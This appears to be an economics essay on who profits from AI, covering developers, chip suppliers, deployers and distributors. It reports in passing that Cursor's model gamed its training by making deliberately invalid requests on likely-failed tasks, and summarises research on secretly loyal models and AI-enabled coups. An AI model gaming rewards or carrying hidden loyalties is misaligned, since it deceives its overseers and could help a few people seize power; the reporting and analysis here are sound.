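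Programming is closer to the work that matters for income. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its programming tool into training signals and can release a new version of its model every five hours. In a randomized comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat by making deliberately invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which went unpenalized because Cursor at first discarded those examples.

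Cursor's test is the most direct evidence here that customer use improves a model. It doesn't show whether the same amount of training on simulated tasks would have helped as much, or whether a company with ten times as many users would gain much more.

Evidence from web search suggests that extra user data may not help a competitor much. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search records to estimate how much its results would improve with more data. They concluded that giving Microsoft access to Google's data on searches and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. The comparison is loose, because search engines learn from clicks differently than AI agents learn from corrections.

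The case for a positive β is stronger if β covers experiments as well as customer data. When hardware is scarce, β multiplies the hardware gap, and the equations stay the same if extra chips improve technology by running more experiments. Revenue that pays for research compute would then improve the leader's technology in the same way, even if the leader learned nothing from its users.

There is even less evidence for ρ. If ρ were 0.5, having technology twice as good would widen the leader's deployment lead by about 41% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in seven months of 2026, which suggests that better models can spread very quickly. But most American companies still used AI lightly or not at all, even though they could buy the best models. The two-loop model also leaves out trade in AI services. If the follower's companies can rent the leader's AI models, a technology gap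 need not lead to a deployment gap, and ρ could be close to zero.

The range for μ may be too low. Sytsma chose values from 0.003 to 0.1 to match spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% of national output (recent cloud spending) to 10% (wartime mobilization). But μ measures how much faster hardware grows in the richer bloc, not the share of output it spends. For ordinary capital, Sytsma assumes that both blocs invest the same share of their income, so the capital gap moves toward the income gap. If hardware followed the same rule, μ would equal −λh. The right side of the hardware condition would then be zero, and any β above zero would make the lead grow.

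In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, this rule would raise μ from 0.05 to 0.15. The lead would grow instead of shrinking, and the gaps would eventually double about every six years. The rule may overstate the leader's advantage, because hardware leads also fade when followers get access to better chips and suppliers. Still, it suggests that the 5% rate of extreme divergence without a self-reinforcing research loop could be much too low if leaders can turn their extra income into chips as readily as into other capital.

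## What developers and holders of compute gain under each view

Sytsma's model compares blocs that each have their own chips, models and customers. Most companies have only some of these and must bargain for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic train leading models but own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft own very large numbers of chips, but their own models are less advanced. How much model developers and chip owners can demand from each other depends partly on which loop is stronger.

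### What a developer has if research is decisive

If the research loop decides who leads, a developer's most valuable asset is its best unreleased model, because that model speeds up the next round of research. Suppose developer A's private model makes its research twice as fast, while the best model on sale makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a year, A does research that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and competitors using the public model do research that would have taken 18. If A releases its private model, competitors can use it too, and A loses that six-month advantage. Releasing the model makes strategic sense only if the income buys enough chips to make up for the loss.

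Research know-how, such as a record of which experiments failed, is also worth more when competitors don't have it. A developer that believes in the research loop should therefore be willing to give up a lot of sales to keep that know-how secret.

Secrecy may not work well. In 2026 Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation. Chinese developers then released no major flagship for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on copying. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis calculated that the gap between the best open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026) considers the model the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. But it is only one model, and Moonshot could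 have collected training data before the defenses improved.

### How a research lead could become political power

A private lead in AI research could give its owner political power as well as better products. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that such an attempt could succeed even in an established democracy.

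The argument starts from the reason coups are hard. Even dictators depend on other people, as *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out. They need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle in three ways:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
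- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them in ways that are hard to detect. The army or the government might then adopt it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

Exclusive access is the only route that follows directly from a lead in research. The other two depend on deployment, because an AI system can't replace soldiers or undermine a ministry from within until the state uses it. A developer with an average model and large military contracts could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than one with a much better model that nobody else uses.

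Exclusive access also requires a lead that lasts long enough to exploit. In hacking, the easiest of these abilities to measure, closed models lead open ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. So far, such abilities have spread within months. But a developer whose research had become several times faster could gain a much larger advantage in the same six months, and outsiders might not know about it.

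Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems with several groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one model is disloyal, as long as the suppliers didn't build on the same model. Sharing access to the strongest systems reduces the advantage any one group gets from them, but it conflicts with the secrecy a developer in a research race wants.

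Depending on other companies' data centers also constrains a developer. If OpenAI's leaders tried to seize power with a private model, they would need to run it on chips that mostly belong to companies like Microsoft and Oracle, which could shut the model off if they noticed in time. Google doesn't face this constraint because it owns many chips as well as its models.

### How quickly a model loses its price advantage

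If deployment is decisive, a developer has to sell its model, and the price of what that model can do will fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 59 cents in two.

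The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches it. It drops by 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, most of the profit from a new ability comes in its first few months.

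Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some performance levels. The benchmarks also leave out much of what businesses pay for. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader wrote that producing finished work involves failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and expected the cost of all that to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the price decline may come from this subsidy.

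Falling prices reduce a developer's profit only if they fall faster than its costs. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Luna is also an OpenAI model, so a leading developer can itself offer earlier levels of performance cheaply. Tabarrok (2026) therefore thinks, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that open models threaten frontier developers less than they seem to.

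### How long competitors take to catch up

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge much more than its costs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

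Earlier flagship open models were usually two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its capability index. But public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Customers' work is more like a private test, since developers can't prepare their models for the exact tasks. A business may therefore notice a larger gap than Raschka's figures suggest.

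The lag limits how much a developer can earn from a new model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in an extra $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it. The developer makes a profit of $1 billion if competitors take four months to catch up, but loses $1 billion if they take two. Two months is about the largest gap the *AI 2027* team saw among the top American companies in February, so other closed models can end a developer's advantage before an open one does. Customers who are slow to switch give the developer more time, and a distributor can delay their switching further.

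In this example, automated research would help even a developer that never got far ahead of its competitors. If automation cut the model's development cost to $1.5 billion, a two-month lead would be enough to make a profit. But if every developer automated its research, competition could force them to pass most of that saving on to customers.

Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. At launch, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Once the weights are public, though, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so Moonshot can't charge much more than the cost of running it.

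A developer can escape this competition by doing work that open models can't yet do. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models take over a task cheaply once they can do it. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, and that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also concludes that a fixed level of capability gives little lasting advantage, so developers have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them. A developer that believes in deployment therefore can't neglect research, because it always needs a new model to sell.

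### How few companies control the supply of chips

Developers need chips under both views, so a company that owns chips can earn money without knowing which view is right.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the supply chain behind these companies is even more concentrated.

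| Stage | Main companies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chipmaking machines | ASML | Only maker |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Makes nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Make most of it |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Designed over 66% of the AI compute in use |
| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Own 71% of AI compute |

OpenAI and Anthropic can switch suppliers more easily at the bottom of this table than at the top. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. There are alternatives to Nvidia too. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is more computing power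 than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that Nvidia's newest chips and Google's TPUs are made with the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology. The two companies also compete for memory. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that Nvidia's share of all such memory rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025. A new chip designer would have to outbid these companies to offer developers a real alternative.

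### Where the profits are now

Chip suppliers currently make far more profit than developers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was 74.8%. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earned about $18 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter.

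| Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| AWS | $46 billion | About $18 billion | 39% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

The comparison isn't perfect. Anthropic's margin would have been about 8% without the charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also spends heavily on research for future models, while AWS earns part of its profit from ordinary cloud services. Even so, Nvidia's operating profit was more than four times Anthropic's revenue.

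Owning data centers takes a lot of capital. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such investment, was −$42.4 billion. Much of this spending goes to Nvidia, which sold $60.1 billion of data-center products to the largest cloud and internet companies in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Cloud companies therefore hold the chips that developers need, but they paid Nvidia's high prices to get them.

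Nvidia also faces risks. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and it would still owe suppliers large sums if demand for AI dropped. It also expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% the following quarter.

### How a developer and a supplier might split the gain

In a hypothetical case, a supplier owns chips that would earn $10 billion a year from ordinary customers, while a developer with automated researchers could use them to produce $30 billion a year. Renting the chips to the developer would create an extra $20 billion a year, and the rent would determine how the two companies split it.

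If there is only one developer and one supplier, neither can get the extra $20 billion without the other, so an equal split is a natural guess. The developer would then pay $20 billion in rent, and each company would be $10 billion better off than without a deal.

Now suppose many suppliers own equally good chips and only this developer can automate research. A supplier that asks for $20 billion loses the deal to one that asks for $15 billion, and this competition pushes the rent down to barely above $10 billion. The developer keeps almost all of the gain.

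If one supplier faces many equally good developers, the developers bid the rent up to almost $30 billion, and the supplier gets nearly everything. A developer does better if it is ahead of the others. If the next-best developer could produce only $22 billion with the chips, the leader has to pay at least $22 billion and can keep up to $8 billion.

| Market | Rent | Supplier's gain | Developer's gain |
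|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one supplier | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One developer, many suppliers | About $10 billion | Almost nothing | Almost $20 billion |
| Many equal developers, one supplier | About $30 billion | Almost $20 billion | Almost nothing |
| One supplier, leader $8 billion ahead of other developers | At least $22 billion | At least $12 billion | At most $8 billion |

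When developers compete for scarce chips, the leader can keep at most the difference between what it can earn with them and what the next-best user could. If that user catches up within a few months, the leader's profit disappears just as quickly. How far competing models lag behind therefore matters as much for a developer's bargaining with suppliers as for the prices it charges.

The real market in 2026 has several large suppliers and several strong developers. The number of suppliers matters less during a shortage, because each can rent its chips to another developer. Leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Suppliers are therefore in a strong position, though a weaker one than a monopolist's, because a developer can seek competing offers from Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

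SpaceX both supplies compute and develops AI. It built large data centers and now rents part of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to Parekh, Anthropic is its biggest compute customer. As in the example, SpaceX may have found that a stronger developer could produce more with the chips and would share the gain. If the research loop turns out to be decisive, SpaceX will have rented a competitor the compute it needed to pull ahead.

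### How contracts and shareholdings change the split

A long contract can fix the rent before anyone knows how much the chips will be worth. If the developer in the example signs a five-year lease for $11 billion a year and then automates its research, it keeps $19 billion of the extra $20 billion. If automation fails and the chips produce only $5 billion a year, the developer loses $6 billion annually, while the supplier still gets its rent.

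Anthropic has taken this kind of risk on a huge scale with its long compute commitments, which Kahn says threaten its margins if demand slows. But short contracts are also risky, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals show. A developer that suddenly finds a way to use far more compute will face the same problem, because its suppliers can raise prices when it needs chips most.

A supplier can also share in a developer's success by owning part of it. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes how large technology companies acquired stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, often as part of compute deals. Siegler sees these stakes as a hedge in case the technology companies' own AI work fails. If the supplier in the example owns 15% of the developer, an equal split gives it $10 billion in extra rent and another $1.5 billion as a shareholder. The stake would also reduce its loss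 if the contract turned out to favor the developer.

The technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic don't give them control, so they gain more profit than power from them. Control over compute gives more direct influence, because a supplier can refuse to renew a contract or offer its newest chips to someone else first. Google has the strongest position of this kind because it supplies Anthropic with chips and also competes with it through Gemini.

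Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects developers to gain the advantage. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so that older capacity soon matters little. But half of new capacity would not give them most of the total, so their share of new chips would have to keep rising. They would probably also lease much of this compute, which would leave them with less power than owning it once the leases ran out.

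### Whether better algorithms make chips less valuable

Holders of compute could lose their advantage if better algorithms let developers do the same work with far fewer chips. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 13-fold each year, today's AI work would soon need only a small fraction of today's chips.

The usual reply is that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* makes this argument with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Whether developers need more chips depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose a better algorithm doubles the work each chip can do, and the price of that work halves. Developers then need 50% more chips if customers buy three times as much work, but 25% fewer if customers buy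 only one and a half times as much.

Demand has responded strongly so far. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. At prices 13 times lower, 4.7 times as much money would buy about 60 times as much AI of a fixed quality. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and now spends more than 20 times that each quarter, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

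These figures don't prove that lower prices caused the growth, because customers also bought better models that could do new kinds of work, and developers bought chips in the hope of future sales. Demand could level off once businesses automate the tasks that AI does well. But falling AI prices haven't yet reduced the need for chips, and the shortage suggests they won't soon.

Automated AI research adds to the demand for chips. If experiments limit how fast that research can go, a developer will want more chips however good its algorithms are. If software can improve very quickly on a fixed stock of chips, developers don't need a growing supply, but each chip becomes more productive, so suppliers can ask for higher prices when contracts end.

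How much of this gain goes to the developer depends on whether it can keep the better algorithm secret. Suppose the leading developer finds a method that raises the value of what it can produce with the chips from $30 billion to $40 billion, while the next-best developer stays at $22 billion. The leader can then keep up to $18 billion instead of $8 billion. If the method leaks and the other developer can also produce $40 billion, the two bid the rent up to almost $40 billion, and nearly all the gain goes to the supplier. Customers could also get part of the gain, since two developers with equally good models would have to compete on price.

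## What deployers and distributors gain under each view

The users of a new technology usually gain more from it than its inventors do. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will keep very little of the value they create. The rest could go to deployers such as banks, to distributors such as Apple, or to the public through lower prices.

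### How much innovators keep

An innovation that makes something cheaper to produce creates a gain for the producer and the buyers to share. In Nordhaus's model, the producer at first sets its price at:

P = C₁ + α × (C₀ − C₁)

Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 (C₀) to $60 (C₁). If the producer's share of the saving (α) is 7%, the chair sells for $62.80, so the producer keeps $2.80 of the $40 saving and buyers get the other $37.20. The producer's share shrinks as patents expire and competitors copy the machine.

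Nordhaus estimated α, the share of each saving that producers keep, by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in the American economy outside farming. The larger this share, the more margins should rise when productivity grows faster. Eight versions of the calculation gave values between about 6% and 10%, and he settled on 7%. He couldn't also estimate from these data how fast the share shrinks, so he assumed 20% a year, which fits evidence on how long companies keep renewing patents. A share of 7% would then fall to about 2.6% after five years and 1% after ten. Nordhaus calculates that innovators keep 2.2% of an innovation's value over its whole life, or between 1.3% and 3.3% under other assumptions.

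The estimate counts only profit above the normal return on an investment, so a developer could earn back all its research spending plus a normal profit and still count as keeping none of the value. The estimate is also an average, and the share varies by industry. Drug companies keep a large part of the value of a new medicine while the patent lasts, whereas farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers or the makers of their equipment.

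Nordhaus found that most of the gain from inventions went to buyers as lower prices, rather than to inventors or deployers. His result covers deployers because he measured extra profits across the whole business sector, including those of companies that used other companies' inventions.

AI developers might keep even less than 2.2%, since competitors match their models within months. Nordhaus also pointed out that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. But a developer can keep its model's weights secret, which an encyclopedia publisher can't do with its articles. If automated research let a developer gain a new advantage before the old one faded, its share could be much larger than the historical average.

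### What an inventor needs besides the invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his influential 1986 paper, Teece explains why inventors often lose out. To make money from an invention, a company also needs what he calls complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, marketing, after-sales service and training. If another company controls these, it may get most of the profit.

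His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more complicated than most hospital equipment, so customers needed a lot of training and servicing, and EMI couldn't provide enough of either. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment to hospitals, could provide both. They copied the scanner's essential features and improved on them. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business two years later, although its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

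Who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and how scarce the complementary assets are. If copying is easy and one company controls a scarce asset, that company can take nearly all the profit. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build or buy the assets it needs. As with chips, an asset that many companies can supply gives none of them much bargaining power.

Under the deployment view, AI models are easy to copy, at least after a few months. Under the strongest form of the research view, they are hard to copy because the leader improves its model faster than others can catch up. Teece's theory therefore predicts that deployers and distributors will do well if the deployment view is right, and developers will do well if the research view is right.

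### What a bank, a manufacturer and a defense ministry control

Customer data and licenses aren't among Teece's main examples, but they play the same role for AI. A developer whose model can assess a loan, design a part or plan a supply route may still lack most of what it needs to do the job.

| Deployer | What it controls | How a developer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | A license, deposits to lend, payment records and customers' trust | Apply for a license or buy a bank |
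| Manufacturer | Factories, suppliers and know-how that nobody has written down | Build or buy factories and hire their staff |
| Defense ministry | Weapons, secret information, trained soldiers and legal authority to use force | It can't buy the legal authority |

These assets let a deployer use AI profitably, but competition determines whether it keeps the profit. Suppose it costs a bank $1,000 to process a mortgage, including a normal profit, and AI cuts this to $600, including a $50 fee to the developer.

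| Which banks use AI | Price of processing | Bank's extra profit | Borrower's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | About $1,000 | About $400 | Almost nothing |
| A few that compete weakly | $800 | $200 | $200 |
| All, with strong competition | $600 | None | $400 |

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to any bank, so access to a model can't keep one bank ahead for long. A bank that earns an extra $400 on each mortgage must have something else its competitors lack, such as better records or staff who already know how to work with AI. Once competitors catch up, the price falls to $600 and borrowers get the gain. A bank with the old costs would then lose $400 on every mortgage, so no bank can safely refuse to use AI.

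A manufacturer may keep its gain from AI longer if competitors need years to build new factories. A defense ministry has no customers to pass a gain on to, but AI could save taxpayers money or make its forces more effective. Even so, the ministry gains little military advantage over an opponent that adopts similar systems at the same time.

Deployers can also lose money when customers use their AI products more. Harvey, a startup that sells AI tools for legal work, had a gross margin of about 50% at the start of 2026. By June it was minus 50%, because customers were using its agents much more and Harvey had to pay for the models behind them (Constantin, 2026, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). In August, Harvey released its own model, adapted from Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. Its margin then turned positive again, partly because of other changes in how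 it used AI.

Harvey already had customers and knowledge of legal work, but it could turn them into profit only once it had an alternative to expensive rented models. The savings were apparently worth falling a few months behind in model quality. At an investor event, Anthropic pointed out that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

### When a developer enters its customers' business

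A developer with a much better private model could use it to compete with deployers instead of charging them a fee. Suppose its new model cuts the cost of processing a mortgage from $600 to $300. If the developer owned a bank, it could charge slightly less than $600, take customers from every other bank and earn nearly $300 on each mortgage, instead of the $50 it used to get in fees.

The developer might not even need to own a licensed bank. Hundreds of banks have a license, so the developer could make them compete for its business, as it could with chip suppliers, and keep nearly all of the extra $300. The license requirement would then keep unlicensed developers out of the market, but the banks would get little of the profit.

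Programming tools are the clearest case of a developer competing with its customers. Anthropic sold its models to the makers of tools such as Cursor and Windsurf, and in 2025 it released its own programming tool, Claude Code, and cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has used this case to argue that closed models give their owners immense leverage over customers. Mensch has an interest in the argument, because Mistral sells open models. Anthropic may also have cut off Windsurf because its competitor OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company.

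In September 2026, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX, which also develops AI, bought Cursor. OpenAI said that other businesses owned by Elon Musk, SpaceX's owner, had broken its terms of service. European law gives customers a right to switch suppliers, according to Constantin, but that doesn't help a deployer whose supplier wants to end the contract.

These cases show that a deployer can lose access to a model when its supplier becomes a competitor, or when a competitor buys the deployer. They are weaker evidence that developers can take over other industries, because a programming tool needs no license or factory and a programmer can try a new one within hours. Anthropic also entered this market without being years ahead of other developers, so a developer can enter a market even if automated AI research doesn't give it a decisive lead.

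Several deployers are reducing their dependence on developers. Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service, sends 80% of customer queries to its own models, and Abridge is building a medical model on open weights from Nvidia. *OpenAI and Anthropic Have a New Threat to Worry About* (Wright, 2026) describes an American startup that wants to help other businesses build custom models. This matters to OpenAI because businesses now provide most of its revenue, as its chief financial officer told investors in August.

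A deployer's own model protects it only while open models remain good enough for its work. If closed models pulled far ahead, Harvey might have to send many more tasks to Claude, and Anthropic could raise the price. Customer data might not protect a deployer for long either, because a developer with a strong model could pay professionals to record their work or learn from its own first customers. Physical assets and legal authority would give longer protection. A developer with a much better model would still need a steelworks to make steel, and a ministry would keep its authority to use force even if someone else had better software.

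### Default placement on Apple's devices

A distributor decides which model users see first, what they pay for it and how easily they can choose another. It doesn't need the best model or a bank's license to do this.

Apple shows how much freedom this gives a distributor in choosing its supplier. In January, Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple that Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini. The models help power a new version of Siri and run on Apple's devices and its private cloud. Apple compared several suppliers before it chose Google. It had already offered ChatGPT through Siri, and ChatGPT is still available in the new Siri app. But the app opens on Siri, as Mendes (2026) describes in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, so users get the assistant built on Google's technology unless they switch.

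Apple may be preparing to add more AI suppliers to Siri. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes unreleased code that would let Claude appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does. Apple may not release the feature, but having it ready could help Apple negotiate with Google.

The reported price suggests Apple is in a strong position. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* mentions earlier reports that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, though Apple hasn't disclosed the terms. IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI* puts the number of Apple devices at over 2 billion. If both figures are right, Google gets less than 50 cents a year per device. Many older devices can't run the new Siri, so the price per user is higher, but still small compared with a typical AI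 subscription.

In web search, the developer pays the distributor. According to US court documents, Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 for default placement of its search engine. Searches bring in advertising revenue, while every request to an AI assistant costs money to answer, so a default position is worth less to an AI developer until it finds a way to earn money from the users it reaches.

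### Bundling and switching models at Microsoft

Microsoft can add AI to software that companies already use. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats, each covering one employee, for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. The company had also begun selling E7, which bundles Copilot with office software, security products and a system for managing AI agents. Within two months, hundreds of large customers had bought millions of E7 seats.

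Reach doesn't guarantee sales, however. Foley (2026) calculates in *Microsoft* that only about 7% of the more than 450 million business users of Microsoft 365 had a paid Copilot license. At the full price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, though many customers get discounts of 20% to 40%. Anthropic earned more than that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, without an office suite. The comparison excludes Microsoft's AI revenue from its cloud, but it shows that a company with a good model can find paying customers without the largest distributor.

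Microsoft's control over which model handles each task may be worth more than the bundle. In October, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Most users therefore leave the choice to Microsoft, which can move work between model developers without making users learn a new product. Its cloud catalog contains more than 11,000 models, and the number of customers building with models from several suppliers grew fivefold in the first half of 2026.

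Microsoft also replaces its suppliers' models with its own. By its own assessment, one of its small models does the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and at much lower cost, though one would expect a cheap model to do well on such tasks. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that in this system "every model is substitutable". Microsoft still offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic for harder work, and because it has invested in both companies, it can gain even when customers prefer their models. In one quarter it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake.

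Being able to switch models gives Microsoft and Apple bargaining power only while several models are good enough. If one developer's model could run a whole department while everyone else's could only write emails, Microsoft would have to offer that model on the developer's terms or risk losing customers. The developer could also refuse to supply Microsoft and sell to businesses directly. OpenAI already reaches users directly through ChatGPT, although it doesn't control a major operating system or an office suite.

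If Gemini were the leading model, Google would be in a better position than Apple or Microsoft because it could put its own model on Android phones without paying another developer. Apple would depend heavily on a competitor in the phone business.

### What slows adoption inside companies

Some very large employers adopted AI in 2026. The accounting firm EY deployed Microsoft's E7 bundle to 400,000 employees, and the bank HSBC committed to 200,000 Copilot seats. Microsoft says customers now take days rather than months to get more than 80% of their users active each month. By October, Copilot had more than five times as many daily users as a year earlier. These figures come from Microsoft, which has good reason to choose flattering ones, and they measure use rather than results. They are compatible with the Federal Reserve economists' finding that most American companies use AI lightly or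 not at all.

Deployers can save time with AI more easily than they can turn that time into output. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial in which it saved users an average of 43 minutes a day. If everyone saved that much, the total would equal the working time of about 48,000 full-time employees. But a hospital can't treat more patients with a few spare minutes scattered across each employee's day. It has to change schedules, combine tasks and perhaps move staff between departments, and it may still lack the beds or operating rooms.

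Many companies also lack the skills to make these changes. Microsoft has set up a division that will place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to help redesign their work around AI. The company first tested this approach for a year, completing over 330 projects for 164 customers. Its Foundry platform for building AI applications has 100,000 customers, so very few of them have received this kind of help. Microsoft's executives also say customers need to learn when extra AI use is worth paying for, and they expect businesses in general to accept these charges more slowly than programmers did.

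Data access is difficult because an AI agent may need records from several departments, while each employee is allowed to see only some of them. A bank's agent can't finish its job if it has too little access, but with too much it may reveal a customer's finances to the wrong person. Microsoft tries to solve this by making agents in its business software follow the same permissions as human users, but a company still has to set those permissions correctly.

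Liability slows adoption most where mistakes are expensive. A bank remains responsible for an unlawful lending decision, and a hospital for a harmful treatment, even if AI recommended it. They need records of what the AI did and people who can check it. One of Microsoft's products has audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions for compliance, which suggests customers take this seriously. Checking takes time, which reduces the saving from using AI, especially if the AI is usually right and the checker has to look for rare errors.

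None of these figures shows how much each obstacle delays adoption. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar companies that face different rules or have different data and staff. Nadella expects adoption by large organizations to be "a decadelong thing", although Microsoft would benefit if investors were patient.

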